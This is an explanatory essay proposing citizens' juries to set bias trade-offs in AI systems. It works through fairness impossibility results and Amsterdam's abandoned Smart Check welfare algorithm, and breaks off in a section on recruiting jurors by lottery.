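# Citizens' juries and other deliberative mini-publics as a way to set bias trade-offs in deployed AI systems

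## What mini-publics are and why they are proposed for fairness decisions

A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot to learn about a public issue, discuss it, and recommend or decide what to do. Governments have convened mini-publics on hospital sites, nuclear reactors, abortion law and climate policy. More recently, organisers have convened them on artificial intelligence. A citizens' jury is a small mini-public that works on one defined question. One met in Manchester in 2019 to discuss AI decisions in criminal justice, recruitment and healthcare, according to the Data Justice Lab (2022), a research group at Cardiff University.

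A computer system that scores people for risk makes mistakes, and it often misjudges members of one group more often than members of another. Engineers can shift such an imbalance but usually cannot remove every form of it at once, so someone has to decide which form to accept. Some researchers now propose that mini-publics of randomly selected citizens make that decision, or at least advise on it.

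### The main forms

Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, define mini-publics as processes in which randomly selected participants deliberate on a specific topic with the help of information and reach a public judgment with recommendations. In selection by lottery, or sortition, organisers normally invite a large random sample of the population, then draw the panel at random from those who volunteer, with quotas for attributes such as age, gender and education. The members read briefing material, question experts, talk in small groups, usually with a trained facilitator, and finish by voting or writing a text together. This process is slower than a referendum or an open consultation and involves fewer people. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, describes the difference as one between breadth and depth of participation.

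Mini-public formats vary a good deal in size and duration. Česnulaitytė compared 289 cases in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 report by the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries). Four of the formats matter most here.

| Form | Average panel | Average meeting time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 34 people | 4.1 days, spread over about 5 weeks | Collective recommendations |
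| Planning cell | 24 people per cell, often with several cells in parallel | 3.2 days in a row | A citizens' report stating a collective position |
| Deliberative poll | 226 people | 1.6 days in a row | A survey of opinions before and after discussion |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 people | 18.8 days, spread over about 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations, adopted by vote |

The figure of 34 for juries is a little misleading because the OECD also counts Canadian and Australian panels of around 36 to 45 people as juries. Juries on the original American model usually have 12 to 24 members and run for three to six consecutive days. Planning cells differ from juries mainly in that their small groups work without facilitators, which saves money but lets the more confident members dominate.

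Mini-publics differ more in what they produce than in size. In 2018, a citizens' jury in the Forest of Dean, in England, chose a location for a hospital from several options. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered five large subjects, including abortion, and its recommendations led the government to call a referendum. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey members at the start and end and report how opinion changed, without asking them to reach agreement. In South Korea in 2017, 471 people took part in such a poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They favoured resuming, and the government did so.

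Juries also cost far less than assemblies, with an average of about €67,000 compared with €1.8 million, according to Česnulaitytė's *Key trends*, another chapter of the same report. Public authorities had used the jury 115 times by late 2019, more than any other format. A choice about one algorithm is also closer in scale to the hospital question than to a constitutional one, which probably helps explain why juries come up so often in proposals about AI.

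### Origins and current scale

The political theorist Robert Dahl suggested a randomly selected advisory body in 1970. He later described a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens who would deliberate on one issue for a year. He meant it to complement legislatures.

Smaller versions appeared in practice at almost the same time. In Germany, the sociologist Peter Dienel devised the planning cell in 1969 or 1970 and ran the first one in 1971, according to the eulogy *Peter C. Dienel*. In the United States, the political scientist Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a dissertation on social ethics. The Jefferson Center's *Our history* describes his aim as a process that would strengthen both reason and empathy in public discussion. Crosby founded the centre in 1974 to develop the process, and the first jury met in Minnesota that year to consider health-care plans.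 Neither man knew of the other's work until about a decade later, according to the obituary *Ned Crosby, 1936-2022*. In 1988 the American political scientist James Fishkin added the deliberative poll, which combined the jury idea with the sampling methods of opinion research. The early formats dealt largely with technically complex matters such as urban planning and technology assessment, according to Grönlund and Setälä's *Deliberative mini-publics*, so a question about an algorithm is fairly close to what their inventors had in mind.

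The latest international count, in the OECD's *Innovative public participation*, lists 733 mini-publics in 34 countries between 1979 and 2023. According to the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*, more than 80,000 randomly selected people took part in those within OECD countries, and the yearly number of mini-publics peaked at 62 in 2021. Spada and Peixoto regard the OECD's database as an undercount because it relies on contributors to report cases. Mini-publics have continued since the count ended, with 58 beginning or finishing in Germany alone in 2025, according to *2025 review* (2026).

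### When a system's errors fall unequally

Suppose a bank gives every loan applicant a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of not repaying, and refuses anyone who scores above a threshold of 60. Refusing someone who would have repaid is a false positive, and lending to someone who then defaults is a false negative. Raising the threshold to 70 reduces false positives and increases false negatives.

Now suppose the applicants come from two districts, Hillside and Riverside. The bank refuses 10 of every 100 Hillside applicants who would have repaid, and 20 of every 100 such applicants in Riverside. A reliable applicant in Riverside is therefore twice as likely to be wrongly refused, and may reasonably call the system unfair. But the bank can point out that people who score 65 default equally often in both districts, so the score means the same thing wherever the applicant lives, and that it applies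 the same threshold to everyone.

Both statements can be true of the same system. The bank could narrow the gap by raising the threshold for Riverside only, but it would then accept a Riverside applicant with a score of 65 while refusing a Hillside applicant with the same score, and it would make more bad loans. It could also lower the threshold for Hillside until reliable people there were wrongly refused as often as those in Riverside, which would equalise the error without helping anyone in Riverside. The bank can calculate how each option would affect it and its applicants, but choosing between them requires a judgement about which harms to accept.

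### Wong's argument that the choice is political

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong built a general argument on this kind of conflict in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Wong's main case is COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as medium or high risk more often than white ones. The developer, Northpointe, relied on a different idea of fairness when it replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate whatever their race.

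Wong criticizes what he calls the technical view, on which researchers take a definition of fairness as given and then build the most accurate system that satisfies it. This approach needs a definition that nobody seriously disputes, and none exists. By 2018 one researcher had counted 21 definitions in the technical literature. Philosophers disagree about the underlying concept, and the popular measures conflict mathematically in all but unrealistic cases. Fairness also competes with other goods. In the COMPAS case, a constraint that reduces wrongful detention may also lead to the release of more people who go on to commit violent crimes.

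A judge wants to know how many of the people rated high risk will reoffend, while a defendant cares about the chance of a wrong rating. Each fairness measure serves someone's concern, so choosing one favours some people over others. Wong then appeals to the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whom a decision significantly affects is entitled to a say in it, directly or indirectly. If that is right, developers have no special authority to make the choice, even if they are skilled at the mathematics.

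Anti-discrimination law may not be enough to settle fairness decisions. Wong grants that the law identifies the common kinds of discrimination, but says that it changes slowly and that algorithms can sort people along lines no statute mentions. There is also some evidence that developers' judgment would be a poor substitute for the public's. *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017) found that demographic traits predict people's beliefs about what is fair in an algorithm. Computer scientists are not demographically representative of the public, so their choices may differ from the public's.

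Legislatures, regulators and courts also make political decisions, and some critics would leave choices about AI largely to experts, so the case for a citizens' jury needs a further argument. Wong's objection to polling points towards mini-publics, although he does not propose them by name and leaves the method of public deliberation for later work. Other researchers had asked online participants to vote on which features an algorithm could fairly use, and had designed the system around the votes. Wong thinks this inadequate because voters do not have to give reasons or respond to other people's. A mini-public is one way to have an exchange of reasons when the affected population is too large to meet. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) directly explores citizen juries as an alternative to expert-led AI ethics.

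### What kind of reasons count

People who exchange reasons need some standard for telling good ones from bad. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, gives the example of a bank that must justify an automated refusal to a customer. The bank appeals to its own standards, perhaps the past success of its statistical methods, and the customer rejects them. Always accepting the bank's standards would make accountability a formality, while always accepting the customer's would let any individual veto even a careful and accurate system.

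Binns's proposed solution is public reason, an idea from political philosophy. It requires those who hold power over others to justify how they use that power by principles that all reasonable people could share, not by a contested doctrine. Equal basic liberty and equality of opportunity are typical candidates.

This works better for excluding bad reasons than for choosing between options. It would exclude a bank's plain dislike of Riverside. But equality of opportunity supports both the Riverside applicant who complains about wrongful refusals and the bank's policy of treating equal scores equally. Wong makes a similar point about the philosopher John Rawls, arguing that agreement on shared political principles gives too little guidance to rank the claims of different groups. Once the bad reasons are excluded, several defensible options remain, and people still need a procedure for picking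 one.

### Four conditions from health policy

Wong takes that procedure from "accountability for reasonableness", a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for rationing health care. No health system can pay for every useful treatment, and there is no agreed principle detailed enough to settle which patients should go without. Daniels and Sabin therefore proposed four conditions that would give a patient who is refused treatment sufficient reason to accept the decision as legitimate and fair. Wong adapts these conditions to algorithms.

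The relevance condition requires decision-makers to rely on evidence and principles that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the question. Including a broad range of affected people tests whether they have done so. Critics object that "fair-minded" is undefined, and Wong favours an amendment by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers must look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, this means choosing the option most acceptable to the people who like it least. The amended condition is stricter, but it is not neutral, because it would stop a jury from overriding the claims of badly affected people for the sake of overall efficiency, which some jurors might want to do.

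Publicity means that everyone can see the decision and the reasons for it. Wong adds that developers must explain in non-technical language what the system does and which groups gain or lose from it. If a company fails to do this, he regards its choice of fairness measure as illegitimate.

The revision and appeal condition requires ways to challenge a decision and to change it when new evidence or arguments appear. This matters particularly for people who had no part in the original decision. The last condition, enforcement (which Wong calls "regulative"), requires public authorities to make sure the other three are met, including by private companies, which answer first to their shareholders.

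### Conditions for a legitimate jury decision

Deliberative theory adds requirements about the meeting itself and its connection to power. The chapter *Mini-publics* names inclusion, equality of voice and reasonableness as the aims of such bodies. Harris (2019), in *Deliberative mini-publics*, argues that their success depends on their design and on their links to the institutions that make political decisions. Put together with Wong's framework, this gives six conditions that a jury's decision on a bias trade-off should meet:

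1. A chance of inclusion. The people whom the system affects can end up in the room. This is weaker than the all-affected principle, since a lottery gives most of them only a chance of a say, and it gives nothing to anyone whom the organisers leave out of the draw.
2. Adequate information. Members understand what the system does, what errors it makes, who bears them, and what each alternative would cost.
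3. An equal hearing. Every member can speak and get a serious response. Wong warns that deliberation can shut out people who do not argue in an academic style, so this has to cover those who make their point by telling what happened to them.
4. Public reasons. The jury publishes its grounds along with its conclusion, and they are grounds that the people who lose by the decision could recognise as relevant.
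5. Uptake. The commissioning body, meaning the authority, company or research team that convened the jury, acts on the recommendations or explains publicly why it will not.
6. The possibility of revision. Affected people can challenge the decision later, and someone has the power to reopen it.

The choice of format trades some of these against others. A jury of 24 has time for each member to speak and for the group to write out its reasons, but any particular affected person has a very small chance of a seat. A deliberative poll can seat several hundred people, but it produces no joint statement of reasons.

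## The choice a jury would face, worked through on Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, an algorithm that scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. No citizens' jury took part. City officials chose the definition of fairness, a council of benefit recipients and advocates objected to the whole idea, and the city abandoned the project after a trial on real applicants. The city disclosed its code, documents and test results, which is rare, so we can use real numbers to describe the decision a jury would have faced.

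Most of those numbers come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical account by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Data protection law stopped the city from handing over applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back totals for each group, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. The reporters therefore had to place some trust in the city's totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, though the reporters saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the figures.

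### What Smart Check did

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and in some cases visit the home unannounced. Payment may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which Lighthouse produced with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

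The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find real problems in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 residents spared from debt collection. These debts arise when people have to repay benefits they were not entitled to, so an applicant does not necessarily gain when the screening misses an error.

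The model used 15 features of an application, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect fairly easily, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. It gave each application a risk score, and those above 0.56 went forward as "investigation-worthy", the city's term for needing a closer look.

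A flag led to human review, not automatic refusal. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one employee would first check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. The harm of a false positive was therefore unwarranted scrutiny, which can be stressful or worse for someone waiting for money to live on.

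### Four measures of who fared worse

Lighthouse published results for the original model, before the city tried to correct its bias. Scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group, they come out roughly like this:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and investigation-worthy | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, but not investigation-worthy | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but investigation-worthy | 261 | 243 |
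| Not flagged, and not investigation-worthy | 393 | 226 |

Every common measure of fairness compares some ratio of these four numbers across groups. Lighthouse examined four of them:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged people, out of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
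| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those who should not be flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Statistical parity means flagging the same share of each group. The model didn't meet that standard, as it flagged non-Dutch applicants about one and a half times as often as Dutch applicants. The gap in false positive rates was larger. Among applicants whose paperwork was in order, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The difference in false positive share was smaller, at about 29%.

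The false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that were wrong, reverses the result. A flag on a Dutch application was right 60% of the time, compared with 67% for the others, so a Dutch applicant could fairly object that the city needed less evidence to investigate someone like him.

The counts also give a false negative rate, the share of applications worth investigating that the model failed to flag. It was about 56% for Dutch applicants and 41% for non-Dutch ones. The higher rate favoured Dutch applicants if the error was never discovered, since they kept money they were not entitled to, but it left them with a debt if the error was discovered a year later.

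### Why no adjustment could equalise them all

A city might hope that a better model would make every row of the table equal. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why this is generally impossible. In her analysis of COMPAS, the reoffending tool that ProPublica had criticised, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that ties a group's error rates to its base rate. It has four terms:

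- *p* is the base rate, here the share of a group's applications that are investigation-worthy.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are investigation-worthy. It equals one minus the false discovery rate.
- FNR is the false negative rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

Take a group of *N* applicants. It contains *pN* investigation-worthy people, and the model catches all of them except the fraction FNR, so the number of correct flags is *pN*(1 − FNR). For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who should not be flagged. *N* cancels, which leaves:

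FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

To try this on Amsterdam's figures, one first needs the base rates. The model wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants, and those people made up 25.86% of the Dutch applicants who should not have been flagged. People in that position were therefore 13.70/25.86, or 53%, of the Dutch group, and the base rate was the remaining 47%. The same calculation gives about 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Putting the numbers in:

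- Dutch: 0.470/0.530 × 0.396/0.604 × 0.444 ≈ 0.26
- Non-Dutch: 0.597/0.403 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.592 ≈ 0.44

Both agree with the published false positive rates, as they must, because the equation is pure bookkeeping and holds for any model.

Now suppose the city had built a model that was equally reliable for both groups in two respects. In each group 64% of flags are correct (PPV = 0.64), and the model misses half of the investigation-worthy applications (FNR = 0.5). The last two factors in the equation are then identical for everyone, and only the base rate differs:

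- Dutch: 0.470/0.530 × 0.36/0.64 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25
- Non-Dutch: 0.597/0.403 × 0.36/0.64 × 0.5 ≈ 0.42

An applicant who does not warrant investigation would face a 25% chance of being wrongly flagged if Dutch and a 42% chance if not. Further work on the model could not remove this gap while the other two quantities stayed equal. More people in the non-Dutch group warrant investigation, so the model flags more people there, and the wrong flags fall on a smaller number of people who do not warrant it.

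The city can't equalise false positive rates, miss rates and the reliability of flags all at once, and Chouldechova lists the options. The city could accept unequal false positive rates. It could lower the non-Dutch rate to 25% and keep flags equally reliable, but the equation implies that it would then miss about 70% of the investigation-worthy applications from non-Dutch people, compared with 50% from Dutch people. Or it could set the false positive rate at 25% and the miss rate at 50% for both groups and accept that flags would be less reliable for Dutch applicants. About 36% of flagged Dutch applicants would then be wrongly flagged, compared with about 25% of flagged non-Dutch applicants.

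The numbers for COMPAS are very similar. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39% of white defendants. Matching the two groups' false positive rates while keeping a high-risk label equally reliable would have meant missing around 70% of the black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova thinks that letting the label's reliability differ may be best in at least some cases, partly because a small difference there allows a wide range of error rates. This is a judgement about consequences and doesn't follow from the algebra.

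### The same conflict in the scores

One might wonder whether the problem lies in the crude step of applying a threshold. It does not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result about the scores themselves. They took three conditions that people had put forward as versions of fairness:

- Calibration within groups. Of the people in a group who receive a score of 0.6, 60% really are investigation-worthy, and likewise for every other score.
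- Balance for the negative class. People who are not investigation-worthy receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class. People who are investigation-worthy receive the same average score in both groups.

The core of the proof is short. If scores are calibrated, then adding up everyone's score in a group gives exactly the number of investigation-worthy people in it, because each batch of people with a score of 0.6 adds 0.6 per person and is 60% investigation-worthy. Let *x* be the average score of people who are not investigation-worthy and *y* the average score of people who are. Per head of the group, this gives (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or:

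*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, this is possible only with perfect prediction, where *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. Suppose investigation-worthy people in both groups had an average score of 0.7. With Amsterdam's base rates, everyone else would then average 0.27 if they were Dutch and 0.44 if they were not.

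So all three conditions can hold together only if the model never errs or the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting all three requires nearly error-free prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies however the scores are produced, including by a team of caseworkers. The researchers expressly decline to recommend one condition over another.

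### What the base rates measure

Everything so far rests on base rates of 47% and 60%. These come from labels that city staff gave to applications they had examined, so they don't measure the share of applicants who cheat. The labels used to train the model came from past investigations, which cover only people whom somebody had already decided to investigate. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the city's ordinary process flagged only around 7% of the benefit population. The label covers honest mistakes as well as fraud, and the city admitted that staff had some discretion in applying it.

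If investigators were harsher on one group, the group's base rate would be too high, and the model would learn the harshness as a fact about applicants. A recent Dutch case shows that this is a realistic worry. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at the UWV, the national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. The minister has asked for an investigation, but whatever it concludes, a list of who received fines is not a reliable list of who broke the rules. Chouldechova raises the opposite problem for criminal justice, where many offenders are never caught and so are counted in the data as people who did not reoffend.

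Even a modest labelling error could change which group appears to fare worse. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators had been wrong about one in ten of the non-Dutch applications they labelled investigation-worthy. About 35 of the 354 supposedly correct flags per 1,000 would then be wrongful. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would rise from 33% to 40%, level with the Dutch rate, so the only measure on which Dutch applicants fared worse would no longer favour either group. The gap in base rates would also shrink by almost half, so part of the trade-off would have existed only because of bad records.

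There is no evidence that the error in Amsterdam had this size, or even this direction. When the city checked its caseworkers, it found that they were more likely to wrongly investigate Dutch nationals than others. A jury would still need to know that the conflict between measures is mathematically guaranteed only for the labels used, and that someone ought to check those labels.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

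Officials decided to equalise the false positive share because they wanted each demographic group to bear an equal burden of the harm caused when the city investigates people without cause. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions, not on the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

This position is defensible, but the false positive share measures wrongful flags against the whole group, including the people whom the model was right to flag. If the city had fully succeeded, it would have wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group. With the same base rates, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants would have correct applications, so the false positive rate would be about 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones. The two communities would bear equal burdens, but a non-Dutch applicant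 with a correct application would still be more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

People who think fairness is owed to communities may accept that, but those who think it is owed to each innocent person probably will not.

### What reweighting did

In May 2022 the city ran the original model on applications from the previous year. Staff then re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. Applicants without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

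The team knew the project would end if they could not fix this, so they turned to reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality and less to those involving people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for cases where investigators had found nothing worth pursuing. This weakened the association in the training data between non-Western nationality and cases worth investigating, so the retrained model relied less on whatever features had acted as proxies for nationality.

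This worked on the city's chosen measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, took the result as permission to continue.

But reweighting made other disparities worse. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that difference grew too. The city had corrected only for nationality, and a spokesperson later confirmed that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. So officials put migrants' interests ahead of parents' without knowing they were making that choice.

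### The bias reverses

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time the flags had consequences. The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

It also performed badly at its main job. According to Lighthouse Reports, it sent more applications to investigation than the old process had, and was hardly any better at finding those that deserved it. The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, describes a model that seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, with an inconclusive bias analysis. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse has published its data and code, which is a reason to prefer its version, but "inconclusive" may be a fair word for the bias result.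 Splitting 1,600 applications by nationality and by sex, and counting only the wrongful flags, leaves fairly small groups, so chance could account for some of the reversal.

The model probably flagged too many applications because more than half of the cases it learned from were worth investigating, while far fewer of the ordinary applications it later received were, so the threshold of 0.56 was too low. Raising it would have been easy. Nobody has explained the reversal of the bias as convincingly, but it shows that a fairness result from old data may not hold for new applicants. A jury that approved the model based on the 2022 tests would have relied on results that no longer held in 2023.

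De Koning and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the system. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The elected city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

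Applications then went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uneasy about this, saying that abandoning the algorithm was itself a choice in favour of another biased process. He has a point, although it is easier to dispute a caseworker's judgment than a score, and one caseworker's mistakes do not automatically affect every application in the city.

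### The Participation Council

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups, had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier. The council existed to speak for the people whom welfare policy affects and, unlike a mini-public, was not a cross-section of the city.

City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, explained its purpose, data and their analysis of bias, and took questions. Two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, recalled that members distrusted the idea from the start and wanted to know whether it would help or hurt them.

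In response to the council's criticism, the team reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age, which members considered a discriminatory basis for suspecting someone of fraud. The council did not think these improvements to the model's details were enough, and in March 2022 it advised the city to discontinue the project because it affected citizens' fundamental rights.

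The council's main argument was that finding fraudulent applications, which it put at only around 3% of the total, did not justify processing everyone's personal data in this way. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. The council then stopped engaging with the project.

The city went ahead. It ran the first bias test two months later, reweighted the data, and began the pilot the next year. Even the elected council didn't hear about the pilot until the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, had the impression that officials were informing politicians rather than asking them.

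De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would have supported the project. He said there was "too much emotion in that group" about the history of the benefits system, and that its members feared another scandal. They had reason to fear one, because a few years earlier the national government had used a risk-profiling algorithm in a childcare benefits affair and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

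De Koning may still be right that no version of Smart Check would have satisfied the council, but that would be a problem only if the council's job was to approve it. The city wanted advice on how to build the system well, and the council advised on whether to build it at all. The city followed the advice that improved the model and set aside the advice to abandon it. Under the city's own participation rules, set out in openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, organisers should be clear from the start about the scope of participation and what they will do with people's input. If the decision to proceed was not open to the council, the staff should have said so in 2021.

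The city's account gives the council a good deal of credit and links the eventual closure to its concerns, though it is hard to see the council's letter as the cause. Groot Wassink did stop the pilot over the risk of discrimination, which was among the council's objections. But he acted after the pilot's results, and after Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on its algorithms, had also recommended ending the project.

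The city abolished the council in January 2024, explaining in its published decision that an evaluation had found the system was not functioning properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city would consult organisations representing benefit recipients until it had designed a replacement.

### The decisions inside the decision

IJmker said afterwards that the city's many protocols had obscured the political questions, including what bias is and what kind of profiling is justified. A jury on Smart Check would have had to decide at least five questions, and answering one would not have settled the others.

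1. Whether to use the system at all. This comes before any question of measurement, and informed people disagree about it. The human rights organisation Amnesty International wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and has called on public bodies to stop using them at once, according to van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow them for welfare under strict conditions. The alternatives matter here as well. One is the existing caseworkers, with their own bias. De Zwart suggested another, an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to benefits and have not applied.

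2. Which measure of fairness to use. The false positive rate protects the innocent individual, the false positive share spreads wrongful investigations evenly over communities, and the false discovery rate keeps the meaning of a flag the same for everyone. The city made this choice internally.

3. Which groups to compare. Lighthouse obtained results by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, and the city adjusted for only one of these. De Zwart pointed out that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Nobody can check every combination, because the groups soon become too small to measure, so someone has to say which ones matter most.

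4. How large a gap to accept, and at whose expense to close it. A condition that discrimination be ruled out with certainty, which is roughly what Groot Wassink applied, is one that the caseworkers could not have met either. A jury that settled for a limit, say a difference of no more than 10%, would also have to say whether the city could reach it by wrongly flagging more Dutch applicants.

5. Where to set the threshold. Some of the errors that a threshold above 0.56 let through would have come back to applicants as debts, so the jury would have to say how many unnecessary investigations it would accept to prevent one such debt. It might also consider a different threshold for each nationality, but the city would then have to take account of every applicant's nationality, which it had deliberately kept out of the model.

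## Random selection: who gets a seat and who is missed

To put those five questions to a citizens' jury, Amsterdam would first have had to find perhaps 25 people in a city of roughly 940,000. Most people who receive such an invitation turn it down, so organisers usually invite a larger group and draw the panel from those who accept. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, in another chapter of the OECD's 2020 report, found this two-stage method in 59% of the cases they examined. A further 22% used a single stage, in which a polling company usually recruited a sample to match the quotas directly.

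### The invitation

A lottery needs a list of names or addresses, and anyone missing from the list cannot be selected. The Nordic countries have central population registers, which make a lottery easy to run. Britain and the United States have none, so organisers there write to random households from postal lists. These lists under-represent rural areas, Hispanic households and households that do not speak English, according to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025). An electoral register can leave out residents who are not citizens. In Amsterdam the main dispute was about how the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, so a jury drawn from voters in national elections would have excluded everyone in the non-Dutch group.

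German municipalities keep their own population registers, and organisers must ask each one for access. For a national assembly on nutrition, organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to residents of no more than 80 municipalities while giving everyone in the country the same chance of receiving one. This is difficult because some municipalities have only a handful of inhabitants and many will not release the names of more than about a tenth of them. Organisers can equalise the chances by drawing the municipalities by lottery as well. With 84 million residents and 20,000 letters, each person should have a 1 in 4,200 chance of receiving a letter. A village of 1,000 that allows 100 letters should therefore have a 1 in 420 chance of being drawn, since 1/420 × 1/10 = 1/4,200. Organisers had previously relaxed some of their conditions because they lacked a suitable method, and Gölz and colleagues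 designed algorithms that meet them all. These algorithms give everyone an equal chance of being invited, but in most mini-publics equality does not extend beyond the invitation.

### Who accepts

*Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) reviews earlier cases and reports acceptance rates from 1% for two large American forums to 30% for the Australian Citizens' Parliament. Three assemblies on electoral reform had rates of 7.4% (British Columbia), 6.2% (the Netherlands) and 5.7% (Ontario). Citizens' juries had higher rates, with about 20% in Britain and an average of 29.7% across eleven local juries in Spain. Organisers calculate these rates in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but even in the best cases about 70% of people decline.

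People who accept an invitation to a mini-public are better educated and more interested in politics than the population, and more of them are men. One unusually well-documented case is Austria's Good Council, a private mini-public of 50 residents that the heiress Marlene Engelhorn set up to discuss the distribution of wealth and give away €25 million of her inheritance. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) reports that the organisers wrote to 10,000 random residents aged 16 or over and that 1,424 registered. This was 14.2%, more than twice the rate for the government's Climate Council. The pay may have helped, as members received €1,200 per weekend, compared with €100 at the Climate Council.

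The table shows some of the groups among the volunteers. A ratio of 1 means a group volunteered in proportion to its size. The last column gives the number of seats each group would have if seats matched the population, divided by the group's number of volunteers.

| Group | Volunteers | Ratio to population share | Proportional seats (of 50) | Average chance of a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory schooling only | 126 | 0.38 | 12 | 9.5% |
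| University degree | 502 | 2.27 | 8 | 1.6% |
| Lowest income quarter | 212 | 0.60 | 13 | 6.1% |
| Highest income quarter | 498 | 1.40 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Born in Turkey or former Yugoslavia | 47 | 0.33 | 3 | 6.4% |
| Unemployed | 65 | 1.14 | 2 | 3.1% |

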